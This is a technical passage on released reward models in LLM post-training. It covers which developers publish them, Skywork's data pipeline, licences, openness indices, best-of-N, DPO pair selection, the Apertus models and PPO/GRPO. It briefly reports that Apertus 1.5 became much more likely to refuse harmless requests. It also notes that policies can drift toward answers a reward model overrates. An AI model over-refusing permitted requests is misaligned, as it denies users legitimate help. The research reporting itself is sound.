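Part of the training data is public too. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), about another NVIDIA model, lists the RLHF data that NVIDIA reused from Nano: the human-labelled collection HelpSteer3, a commercially usable part of a dataset of human votes from the site Chatbot Arena, and synthetic safety data. NVIDIA also used a reward model made from the same Qwen3 model for this project. *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes the more than 40,000 human-labelled comparisons, which cover science, programming and several languages. NVIDIA released them under a licence that allows commercial use with attribution.

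Ai2 took the same approach earlier with OLMo 2. For both the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, it published the base model, the SFT and DPO checkpoints, the finished model and a reward model. It also published a reward model with Tülu 3 8B, the one that Zhou and Li tested. However, the last stage of OLMo 2's training used verifiable rewards, and the reward model only supplied the critic's starting weights. The DPO data would therefore reveal more than the reward model about what OLMo 2 learned to prefer. Ai2's card does not explain the reward model's role, whereas NVIDIA's cards are explicit about the role of theirs.

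### When the developer keeps it

Meta trained reward models for Llama 2 and Llama 3 but published the finished instruct models without them. Llama 2 had two, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Meta's technical reports describe how it trained the reward models, but nobody outside Meta can use them to score an answer. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who run an index of AI openness, complain that little about Llama is open except the weights, which they call "the most inscrutable component".

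OpenAI did the same with InstructGPT. In October 2026 NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 Super, the successor to Nemotron 3 Super, but the list of published checkpoints did not include the new reward model trained for it. NVIDIA had published three reward models before this one, so it seems to decide case by case whether to release them.

If an instruct model has no published reward model, the developer may never have trained one. A developer who used only DPO, verifiers or a prompted LLM judge has no reward model to withhold. Unless the developer documents the training, outsiders cannot tell whether a reward model was withheld or never existed.

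### Reward models for no particular instruct model

Some developers publish reward models as general tools. NVIDIA offers a collection of them for research and production. One of these, *Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle*, rates how well an answer fulfils a principle that the user supplies, such as clarity. NVIDIA built it from Qwen3-32B using HelpSteer3 data.

An older example, NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward*, is a version of a Llama model that returns one number for a text of up to 4,096 tokens. Llama users can score answers with it, but it is not a substitute for the reward model that Meta kept private. Its scores reflect the judgments of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 annotators, so they are not evidence of what Meta rewarded. Scores from other third-party reward models, however accurate, are not evidence of this either.

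### Open releases in 2026

NVIDIA's Nemotron line is known to have included a reward model in 2026, with Super in March and Ultra in June, but the later Nemotron 3.5 list has none. Ai2's Olmo line and Reflection AI's Beam are not known to have included one that year.

Olmo 3, released in November 2025, was still Ai2's newest generation of models in Dingemanse and Liesenfeld's European Open Source AI Index when the index was last updated in August 2026. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, praised the release for its data, software, details of reasoning training and a new post-training dataset called Dolci. Its summary does not mention a reward model, but this is weak evidence that there was none, since the summary is short and could easily have left one out.

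Reflection AI, an American start-up, released the weights of Beam, a model with about 500 billion parameters, in October 2026. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) lists the other items in the release, which include compressed versions, code templates for fine-tuning, tools that measure how fine-tuning changes the model's abilities and safety guardrails, a drafter model, and ready-made settings for several programs that run language models. The list does not include a reward model. A company could use the release to adapt Beam to its own programming tasks and check whether the guardrails still work, but to continue RLHF it would have to find a reward model elsewhere or train one.

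### How Skywork built Skywork-Reward-V2

Skywork-Reward-V2 is probably the best-documented third-party release. Skywork's researchers suspected that open reward models were weak mainly because their preference data were narrow, carelessly labelled or both, so they kept the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and focused on improving the data.

SynPref-40M is a collection of 40 million preference pairs gathered from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face. Over 99 per cent of the pairs contain text written by language models, and over 95 per cent are in English. Requests for information make up 40 per cent, programming 33 per cent and creative writing 4 per cent.

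The first stage of selection began with 80,000 pairs from Skywork's previous dataset. For each pair, language models identified the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and which qualities the user wanted, and wrote a guideline for judging it. Fewer than 20 annotators then checked pairs under a written protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims, and they could consult language models but had to make the final judgement themselves.

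The team then repeated a cycle eight times:

1. Train a reward model on pairs labelled by language models, and test it on pairs labelled by people.
2. For each human-labelled pair, fetch similar pairs from the unchecked pool, with more of them where the reward model did badly.
3. Have several language models label the fetched pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples, and combine their votes.

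For each pair, the number of similar pairs the team fetched depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice. If p was 0.5 or less, meaning the model was wrong or undecided, the team fetched eight. Otherwise it fetched 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a pair with p = 0.6 brought in four more and one with p = 0.9 brought in one. The labelling effort therefore went mostly to the kinds of question where the model was weak. This stage produced about a million pairs.

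The second stage dealt with the remaining tens of millions of pairs and involved no people. One filter kept a pair unchanged if the best reward model so far agreed with its label, and otherwise had language models judge it again. For a second filter, the team trained a separate reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. A pair passed if its original label agreed with that model and also with either the language models or the best reward model. About five million pairs passed this filter without any new labelling. In the end, 26 million pairs were left for training.

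Human annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. The total, roughly 100,000, is less than half a per cent of the final training set. At Skywork's estimate of 10 to 70 cents each, these labels cost roughly 8,000 to 80,000 dollars. In a test on one round of the first stage, selection by people raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for selection by language models alone.

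The labelling rules mattered at least as much as using human annotators. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points with the descriptions and guidelines, and 3.2 with the full protocol, which included search and other tools. A developer who publishes preference pairs without the labelling rules therefore leaves out something outsiders would need to extend the data to the same standard.

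Skywork trained eight reward models from this work. Four start from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, two from Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion, and two from Llama 3.1 8B. For one of the Llama 3.1 models, an experimental version, Skywork swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 14 million discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data. This model averaged 88.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for the standard version. Many of the discarded pairs may have been labelled the wrong way round, but Skywork did not check the labels closely and recommends the model only for research.

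Skywork's plain scalar models, with eight billion parameters or fewer, scored higher on most benchmarks than much larger generative ones. This does not necessarily contradict NVIDIA's reason for choosing generative reward models, because NVIDIA was concerned with whether a reward model stays reliable while a policy trains against it, which fixed benchmarks do not measure.

### Was the data ever published?

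Skywork appears never to have published SynPref-40M. The documentation in its code repository has links to the eight models and instructions for running them, but as of April 2026 it had no link to the dataset. On the paper's Hugging Face page, one reader asked whether the data would be released, and another asked for the data or the code that selected them. Neither comment had a visible reply in May 2026. The page lists one dataset that cites the paper, but without enough detail to identify it.

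On Blankvoort's scale, Skywork disclosed its filtering method thoroughly but withheld the full dataset. Licensing and privacy, the usual obstacles, do not seem to explain why. Skywork collected only pairs whose licences allow redistribution, and it keeps files on licences, attribution and conditions of use. It also searched the data for personal information and flagged 0.07 per cent of the pairs, most of them for trivial reasons. An outsider could collect similar public pairs, but Skywork has not released the human labels and corrections it added.

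Skywork found that 16 of the top 20 models on the reward model benchmark RewardBench directly or indirectly used the same base model or very similar training data. Many were derived from Skywork's first series of reward models or the published data behind it. Skywork takes this as a sign that open reward models had stagnated since September 2024. The company had a new product to promote, and its count does not separate models with a common base from models with similar data. Still, the top 20 provided far fewer than 20 independent measures of what makes a good answer, so anyone who uses several reward models to check each other needs to look at their lineage first.

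### Licences

A reward model usually starts from someone else's language model and inherits that model's conditions. Its developer can add restrictions but cannot remove them.

| Reward model | Starting model | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, four models | Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, four models | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Llama community licences |
| OLMo 2 reward model, 7B | OLMo 2 SFT checkpoint | Apache 2.0, with Google's Gemma terms for some data |
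| Reward models for Nemotron 3 Nano and Super | Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 |
| Reward model for Nemotron 3 Ultra | Apparently Ultra itself | OpenMDW 1.1 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle | Qwen3 | NVIDIA Open Model License |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | Qwen3 | NVIDIA licence for internal research and development |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Llama 3.1 | Llama terms |

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use and modification. Meta's Llama licences have more conditions, including an acceptable use policy. This creates a trade-off for Skywork's users, because the model Skywork recommends for most purposes is built on Llama. Skywork's best model under Apache 2.0, built on Qwen3 8B, averaged 79.3 per cent on the seven benchmarks, 6.5 points below the recommended model.

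NVIDIA's licences vary more than those of the starting models require. It released some Qwen3-based reward models under Apache 2.0 but limited another to internal research and development, as Featherless' *Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM* (2025) shows. Training data can also add conditions. Ai2 licensed its reward model under Apache 2.0 but noted that Google's Gemma terms also apply, because some training text came from other companies' models. The licence field on the model card does not show these extra terms.

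### How openness indices treat reward models

*Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) presented the first index of openness for instruct models, which graded 15 projects as open, partly open or closed on each of 13 features. Two of these features, "RLHF data" and "RLHF weights", covered the reinforcement learning stage separately from the data and weights of the underlying language model. At most half of the projects shared their RLHF data, which Liesenfeld and colleagues considered a serious obstacle for smaller research groups because such data take so much human labour to produce.

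"RLHF weights" could have meant either the reward model or the finished policy. The successor, the European Open Source AI Index, hosted by Radboud University in the Netherlands, scores the policy's weights. Its 14 features include "End User Model Data" and "End User Model Weights", which it defines as the weights of the model that the end user interacts with. End users never interact with a reward model, so a developer can get full marks for weights while keeping its reward model private, and publishing it would not raise that score. Preference data do count, under "End User Model Data", because they helped train the end user's model.

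The 27 August 2026 version of the European Open Source AI Index lists about 120 model families, apparently in order of openness. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China, comes first, followed by the Swiss model Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo. Llama 2 and Llama 3 are near the bottom. The entry for NVIDIA's own models is still Llama Nemotron, an earlier family, so the index does not yet cover the Nemotron 3 releases that included reward models. A model can rank high without a trained reward model, as Apertus does, since its developers used a written charter and a prompted judge.

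Artificial Analysis runs a second index, which combines the availability of weights with the transparency of data and methods, according to its *Openness Index Methodology*. When the index launched in December 2025, OLMo led with 89 points, and Nemotron Nano 9B v2, a predecessor of Nemotron 3, had 67. Artificial Analysis credited both for their data and documentation, not for reward models.

The Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024, is a pass-or-fail standard. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) explains that for a system to qualify, people must be free to use, study, modify and share it. The developer must provide the weights and the complete code for training and running the system. The developer does not have to provide the training data, but must give enough information for a skilled person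 to build "a substantially equivalent system". The Open Source Initiative's checklist of required components covers data, code and the model, but has no separate entry for a reward model.

The definition therefore does not explicitly require a developer to publish its reward model's weights. It also applies to "other structural elements" of a system, but counting a reward model among them is a stretch, because the reward model plays no part in the system once training is over. The requirements for code and data are a stronger basis for requiring some disclosure. If a developer trained its assistant against a reward model, the complete training code should include the code for that reward model. A skilled person could also hardly build an equivalent assistant without knowing where the preference pairs came from and how people labelled them. On this reading, a developer may withhold the reward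 model itself but must publish enough for others to train a similar one.

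## Scoring, selecting and labelling answers with a released reward model

A downloaded reward model is useful even to someone who never runs reinforcement learning. They can use its scores to choose which of several answers to show a user, which to use as training examples, and which two to put in a preference pair. They can also use the scores to check the labels in datasets that others have published.

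### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, a program samples N answers to a prompt from a language model, scores each with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring answer. The language model's weights do not change. Because the program compares only answers to the same prompt, neither the free constant in the scores nor their scale affects the result.

To work out how far this moves the answers from those of the starting model, imagine ranking every answer the model could give by its score, so that each answer has a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of N samples lands below u only if all N do, which has probability uᴺ, so its density at u is N · uᴺ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density. For the best of N samples, log u averages −1/N, which gives

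KL(π_N ‖ π₀) = log N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for divergences computed with natural logarithms).

This formula is an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers give it as exact. The formula's derivation treats percentiles as continuous, which fails when single answers are fairly probable. In their example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. Best-of-16 then returns the better answer almost every time, and the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any N. For open-ended prompts the formula is very close, because any particular long answer is improbable. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the bound exceeds the true divergence at N = 16 by less than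 0.0005 nats.

Beirami and colleagues also proved a limit on the win rate, which is how often the answer selected from N samples beats a single ordinary sample. If someone draws N + 1 answers, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the extra one beats the other N with probability 1/(N + 1). The win rate is therefore at most N/(N + 1). A win here means a higher score from the reward model, so people may prefer the selected answer much less often.

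| N | Upper bound on divergence (nats) | Upper bound on win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

Best-of-N can increase an answer's probability by at most a factor of N, whereas reinforcement learning has no such limit. This makes best-of-N a comparatively cautious way to use a reward model of unknown quality, although it still selects a bad answer if the reward model mistakenly scores that answer highest among the N.

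Best-of-N sampling generates N answers for every one that the user sees. If the language model and the reward model are the same size, scoring an answer takes about as much arithmetic as writing it, though scoring is quicker because the reward model processes all the tokens at once. Best-of-16 therefore takes about 32 times as much arithmetic on every request as writing a single answer.

### Rejection sampling

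Rejection sampling moves that cost into training. Lambert describes the procedure:

1. Choose a set of prompts, which may be the ones from supervised fine-tuning.
2. Sample 10 to 30 or more answers to each prompt from the current model, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
3. Score all the answers with the reward model.
4. Fine-tune the model on the best ones, with the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning.

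Sampling and scoring 16 answers to each of 10,000 prompts takes 320,000 units. Fine-tuning on the 10,000 best answers adds roughly 30,000, since training on a text takes about three times the arithmetic of reading it. Best-of-16 uses the same total after about 11,000 requests, which a busy service receives in a day or less. However, the fine-tuned model may not match best-of-16 on new prompts, because it has only learned to imitate selected answers to old ones. Best-of-N also works with a model whose weights the user cannot change.

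To select the best answers, the developer can keep the top-scoring answer to each prompt, or pool all the answers and keep those with the highest scores overall. Lambert compares the two methods in an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Pooling keeps two answers to the third prompt, which score 0.9 and 0.7, and none to the fifth, whose best answer scores 0.6. Lambert warns that pooling can favour easy prompts.

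The objection is more basic for a Bradley–Terry reward model, because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant. If the constant for the fifth prompt were 1 higher, the pooled rule would keep all four answers to that prompt and only one other answer. Keeping the top answer to each prompt avoids this problem.

Meta used rejection sampling for Llama 2, and OpenAI and Anthropic used it in earlier work. Lambert is puzzled that nobody has published a fully open reproduction, and suspects that training a reward model involves subtle tricks. If so, a good released reward model would remove the main obstacle to a reproduction.

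### Labelling pairs for DPO

Rejection sampling discards the low-scoring answers, but DPO can use them. A developer samples several answers to a prompt, scores them with the reward model, and records the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Training on these pairs then doesn't require the reward model.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) call this rule MaxMin and compare it with other ways of choosing a pair from the answers of 30 language models. They used a language model as the judge, but the same rules work with a reward model's scores.

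| Rule | How it picks the pair | Answers to judge per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Two answers at random | 2 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random answers, and one of the other three | 4 |
| MaxMin | The best and the worst of all the answers | 30 |
| DeltaQwen | The answers of a large and a small Qwen3 model, with the large one's assumed better | 0 |
| DRTS and DeltaUCB | Two answers with a large predicted gap in quality | 2 |

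DeltaQwen, DRTS and DeltaUCB are based on the "delta learning hypothesis" that the gap in quality between the two answers in a pair matters more than how good either answer is. DRTS and DeltaUCB, new methods from Melikidze and colleagues, use a small reward model to predict each answer's score and how uncertain that score is. The model is retrained as labels come in. The judge then only has to examine the two selected answers. Datasets built this way matched or beat earlier ones with as little as a sixth of the labelled data.

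The saving is largest when the judge is a person or a very large model. With a released reward model of eight billion parameters, scoring all 30 answers takes little compute, which makes MaxMin practical. But with more answers, the top score is more likely to be an overestimate, in which case DPO trains the policy towards the reward model's mistake.

### Checking published preference data

A reward model can also score pairs that someone else has labelled. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five public DPO datasets with FsfairX, an open reward model built on Llama 3 8B. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. The share was higher in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easy to recognise.

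When a label and a reward model disagree, either may be wrong. A second reward model gave similar results, so the disagreements are probably not specific to FsfairX, but two reward models can share the same faults. Training results are better evidence. Djuhera and colleagues built a dataset, UltraMix, from all five collections, keeping pairs with well-written prompts, useful tasks and scores consistent with their labels. It was 30 per cent smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. Filtering on scores alone or on prompt quality alone was not enough, so the reward model accounts for only part of the improvement.

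Average scores are a much less reliable way to compare datasets. In *Rufus-Air* (September 2026), Chang, Cheng and colleagues describe an Amazon training recipe that ends with reinforcement learning against Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. To look for prompts for that stage, they removed empty and otherwise degenerate answers from three public preference datasets and scored the rest with the Skywork model.

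| Dataset | Pairs scored | Mean score, chosen | Mean score, rejected | Gap | Mean tokens, chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 | 1,055 and 624 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 | 439 and 373 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 | 79 and 73 |

Arena's rejected answers score far higher than HH-RLHF's chosen ones, but Chang and colleagues warn against concluding that Arena is the best dataset and HH-RLHF the worst, because scores from different datasets have no common zero point. A difference in zero point alone could account for the 21.29-point gap between the two datasets' chosen answers. The averages also combine the effects of the prompts and the answers, so finding out which dataset has better answers would require scoring answers to the same prompts.

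The gaps are more informative because they do not depend on the free constant. In all three datasets, the Skywork model gives a higher average score to the answers annotators chose than to those they rejected. But it can still rank many individual pairs the wrong way round, and part of the gap may come from length, since Arena's chosen answers are 1.7 times as long as its rejected ones. The gap was also a poor guide to which prompts would work in training. HelpSteer3 had the largest gap, but its prompts proved hard to score reliably during reinforcement learning, and the team settled on those from HH-RLHF.

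### Apertus in 2025: a released reward model and a charter

The Apertus models come from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the supercomputing centre CSCS. Their developers used a released reward model for the first version in 2025 and replaced it in the second.

For the first version, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues divided their prompts into two groups (*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, 2025). The larger group had 380,537 ordinary prompts, mostly technical, factual or mathematical. Each had 21 answers, 11 from other companies' models and 10 from Apertus after supervised fine-tuning. The team scored the answers with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Skywork recommends for most purposes. They then picked two answers per prompt for training, one that scored higher than all ten Apertus answers and one that scored below the 20th percentile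 of those ten.

The training method was quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), which replaces each raw score with a rank. An answer's rank q is the share of Apertus's ten answers to the same prompt that score no higher than it does. An answer that beats eight of the ten has a rank of 0.8, whether the scores run from −9 to −4 or from 12 to 23. The rank therefore removes both the free constant and the scale of the scores. As *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) points out, this means that a given value of β has the same meaning in different domains. For each answer, training minimises

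L = ( q(x, y) − β log Z − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] )²

Z is the sum that DPO has to cancel out because nobody can compute it, but with ranks it has a simple formula. The ranks of the starting model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the sum becomes the integral of exp(q/β) over that range:

Z = β ( exp(1/β) − 1 )

QRPO can therefore learn from one answer at a time. The Apertus team divided β by the length of the answer, which made β about 0.03 on average. At that value, the loss is lowest when an answer that beats all ten becomes about 33 times as probable as before and the probability of an answer with a rank of 0.1 falls almost to zero. The reward model does all its scoring before training starts. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that QRPO and DPO worked about equally well for the 8-billion-parameter model, and that QRPO worked better for the 70-billion-parameter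 one.

The second group had 72,698 contested prompts, whose answers depend on moral or political commitments. Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not use the Skywork model for these. They argue that ready-made reward models reflect criteria that few people dispute, such as correctness and helpfulness, but do not account for the values of a particular population. Earlier research had found that people in different countries want quite different answers from language models.

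For contested prompts, they wrote the Swiss AI Charter, 11 articles based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and respect for cultural diversity. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a general language model, received the full charter with each answer and rated the answer from 1 to 9. The score was the average of the nine possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each. For example, probabilities of 60 per cent for 7 and 40 per cent for 8 produced a score of 7.4. Qwen3-32B then compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs to refine their order, and QRPO used the results in the same way as the Skywork scores.

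In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, 97 per cent of those who took a side on an article thought chatbots should follow it. This is good evidence of support for the principles but little evidence about the judge, since respondents did not see its ratings. Principles such as writing clearly and preventing harm are also easy to agree with. The same Qwen model decided which prompts were contested, and its decisions matched volunteers' labels 73 per cent of the time. Volunteers agreed with each other in only 66 per cent of comparisons, so people also disagree about which prompts are contested.

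### Apertus 1.5: judges instead of a reward model

Apertus 1.5 followed in October 2026. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a preference stage in which prompted language models do all the scoring.

For the fixed dataset, 24 language models with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters answered each prompt. Qwen3-235B, a much larger judge than before, rated every answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, using the rubrics from *ActiveUltraFeedback*. The 6.2 million answers required about 25 million ratings. Each answer's score was the average of its four ratings, and MaxMin turned the scores into 245,898 preference pairs. Chosen answers averaged 4.90 and rejected ones 1.13, so most pairs had one answer near the top of the scale and one near the bottom.

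Xu and colleagues justify MaxMin by saying that Melikidze and colleagues found it the strongest rule, but the summary in *ActiveUltraFeedback* ranks DRTS and DeltaUCB above the earlier rules, including MaxMin. A more serious concern is that the judge was also one of the 24 models that wrote answers. It wrote 21.6 per cent of the chosen answers, more than any other model, although Qwen3.5-397B had a slightly higher average score. Xu and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out that the judge favoured its own answers.

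Most of the training used online DPO, which creates new pairs during training. For each batch of prompts, the current policy generates several answers (12 per prompt for the 8-billion-parameter model and 8 for the 70-billion one). A judge scores them, MaxMin picks a pair, and the DPO loss updates the policy before the next batch. To score answers fast enough, the team switched to a smaller judge, Qwen3.6-27B, and had it rate only helpfulness. Ratings of the four qualities were strongly correlated, and the smaller judge matched or beat the larger one on three benchmarks. The team chose among three Qwen models, so the switch from Skywork's reward model to judges is not evidence that the reward model had worked badly.

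The team trained the 8-billion-parameter model only with online DPO. For the 70-billion-parameter model, online DPO alone produced short, brittle answers, so the team first trained it on the fixed pairs. This raised the average length of its chat answers from 253 tokens to 495.

In this stage, the average score on the team's development benchmarks rose from 49.3 to 54.8 per cent for the smaller model and from 55.3 to 61.2 per cent for the larger. Fresh answers seem to matter a good deal. In a separate test that started from the supervised fine-tuned version of the smaller model, online DPO raised accuracy on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval from 80.2 to 86.1 per cent, while DPO on the fixed pairs left it at 80.0.

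The headline gains probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat, because the team used the development benchmarks to guide its choices. Across all training after pretraining, the smaller model gained 7.7 points on those benchmarks but only 3.5 on a held-out set. Both models also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The charter is now used in a separate, very short final stage. A judge reads an answer alongside the charter and writes advice on how to improve the answer. Training then shifts the model towards the token probabilities it would assign if it had seen that advice. Only the 8-billion-parameter release includes this stage, which raised the model's score for following the charter by 9.9 points. Online DPO, where the judge rated only helpfulness, had already raised that score by 22.5 points.

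## Training an instruct model by reinforcement learning against a released reward model

Reinforcement learning can learn from every answer in a group and from how far apart the scores are, whereas online DPO learns only from the best and worst answers. Errors in the reward model also matter more in reinforcement learning than in the reward model's other uses, because the policy can move step by step towards whatever kind of answer the reward model overrates.

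### One training step

Training repeats the same five operations, usually for tens to thousands of batches of prompts:

1. The current policy writes one or more answers to each prompt.
2. The reward model, whose own weights stay fixed, scores each finished answer.
3. The training program subtracts a baseline from each score, an estimate of what the policy would normally earn on that prompt. The difference is the answer's advantage.
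4. An update to the policy's weights makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.
5. A penalty, a limit on the size of the update, or both keep the policy from drifting too far.

In the simplest version, the update for an answer y to prompt x is proportional to

A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where A is the advantage and ∇ log π is the direction in which changing the weights raises the answer's log-probability fastest. Without a baseline, a prompt whose answers all score around 20 would push every one of them up, including the bad ones. The baseline also has to suit the prompt, because scores for different prompts share no zero.

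Many programs apply the KL penalty token by token. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) gives an example from summarisation in which the reward model's score, 4.50, is added at the end-of-text token, and every other token receives only its own part of the penalty. Suppose that the penalty coefficient β is 0.05 and the answer has 200 tokens, each 5 per cent more probable under the policy than under the starting model. The penalty is then 0.05 × 200 × log 1.05, or about 0.49, and the total reward for the answer is 4.01.

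An answer that hits the length limit has no end marker, so a score read from its last token would be a poor measure of its quality. Ai2's researchers gave such answers a fixed penalty of −10 when they trained Tülu 3, according to *Tulu 3* (2024).

### PPO, REINFORCE and GRPO

The three common algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was used to train InstructGPT, takes its baseline from the critic's running prediction of the reward. If the critic predicts 3.0 after the opening sentence and the finished answer receives 4.0, the advantage at that point is 1.0 in the simplest form of the estimate. The critic thus lets PPO assign different advantages to different parts of an answer.

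PPO can also reuse a batch for several updates, during which the policy moves away from the version that wrote the answers. To keep this safe, it tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy sampled it, and maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip holds ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, the value in *Tulu 3*, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it is 20 per cent more probable than when it was sampled. Clipping limits how far the policy moves on each batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the starting model over the whole run.

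REINFORCE needs no critic. In the version NVIDIA has used, the policy generates four answers to a prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the average score of the other three. GRPO instead subtracts the whole group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the reward model gives four answers scores of 12, 9, 9 and 6, the mean is 9 and the standard deviation is √((9 + 0 + 0 + 9)/4), or about 2.12.

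| Answer | Score | Score minus group mean | GRPO advantage | REINFORCE advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | 1.41 | 4 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 6 | −3 | −1.41 | −4 |

Both algorithms raise the probability of A, lower that of D and get no signal from B and C. GRPO applies the same advantage of 1.41 to every token of A, good or bad, because it has no critic to score tokens individually.

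Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it updates the model as strongly on a group of answers with nearly equal scores as on a group with a clear winner. This matters when the reward model is noisy. If the scores had been 9.0625, 9, 9 and 8.9375, GRPO would have computed exactly the same advantages, even though neighboring scores differ by at most one rounding step of the 16-bit format in Skywork's example. REINFORCE would have given A an advantage of only 0.08.

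Many developers who have a reward model still choose DPO because PPO takes more compute. PPO needs four networks at once: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the critic. In *Tulu 3*, a PPO run against a reward model took about 28 hours on two machines, while a DPO run took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used roughly 14 times the machine time. PPO's average benchmark scores were also slightly lower, although Ai2's researchers had not tuned it much. They used DPO for preferences and PPO only for verifiable rewards.

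### A reward model as the starting point for the critic

A reward model can help with PPO even when its scores are not used in the reward. Developers often start the critic's training from a copy of a reward model, which has almost the same structure. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* explains that this helps because a critic with sensible initial estimates improves the policy's first updates and reduces drift.

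A critic copied from a reward model is not good at first, because Bradley–Terry training uses only the output at the last token, and the outputs at earlier tokens can be almost anything. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a critic that starts from an ordinary reward model needs 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate. The paper proposes training the reward model so that its outputs at earlier tokens are consistent with its final score. One frozen network can then serve as both reward model and critic. This cut peak memory by 27 per cent, the time per step by 19 per cent and the policy's KL divergence by 26 per cent, with similar reward-model scores at the end. The frozen critic did surprisingly well, given that the policy kept changing.

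Ai2's researchers tested both uses of a reward model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Starting the critic, which predicts reward, from a general reward model gave a higher GSM8K score and a higher average across other tests than starting it from the DPO-trained policy. Adding the reward model's scores to the verifiable reward, which was 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, gave a lower GSM8K score than using the verifiable reward alone and made the other results noisier.

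The evidence that OLMo 2's reward model only supplied starting weights comes from its original model card, which now belongs to the "preview" version. In that card, Ai2 states that the 7-billion-parameter reward model initialised the critics for both the 7- and 13-billion-parameter policies, and that it did not benchmark the reward model because the model had no other use. The current card contains neither statement and lists a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model. Someone who reads only the current card could easily assume that OLMo 2 was trained to maximise the reward model's scores.

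*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) supports the original card. Ai2 trained the 13-billion-parameter policy with verifiable rewards in three consecutive rounds, first on a mixture of tasks, then on GSM8K and finally on a harder mathematics set, and reinitialized the critic from the reward model each time. For the 1- and 32-billion-parameter versions, Ai2 used GRPO, which has no critic, and so needed no reward model.

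Developers can also publish the trained critic. *Model Card for Tulu V2.5 13B RM* describes a critic that began as a released reward model and was then trained alongside a PPO policy. It suggests using the critic for further research or to choose better continuations while the matching policy generates text.

### HelpSteer2-Preference: an open chain from data to assistant

In October 2024 NVIDIA published a preference dataset, a reward model trained on it, and an instruct model trained against that reward model. For the dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five annotators judged most pairs on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction. The researchers discarded pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no overall preference, which left a small dataset of 7,118 pairs.

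The reward model started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. It first learned to predict helpfulness ratings and then trained on the comparisons with a modified Bradley–Terry loss,

L = −m log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

where m is 1, 2 or 3 depending on how strongly annotators preferred the chosen answer. A strong preference therefore counts as much as three slight ones. After a final adjustment of its weights, the model scored 94.1 per cent on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 models at the time.

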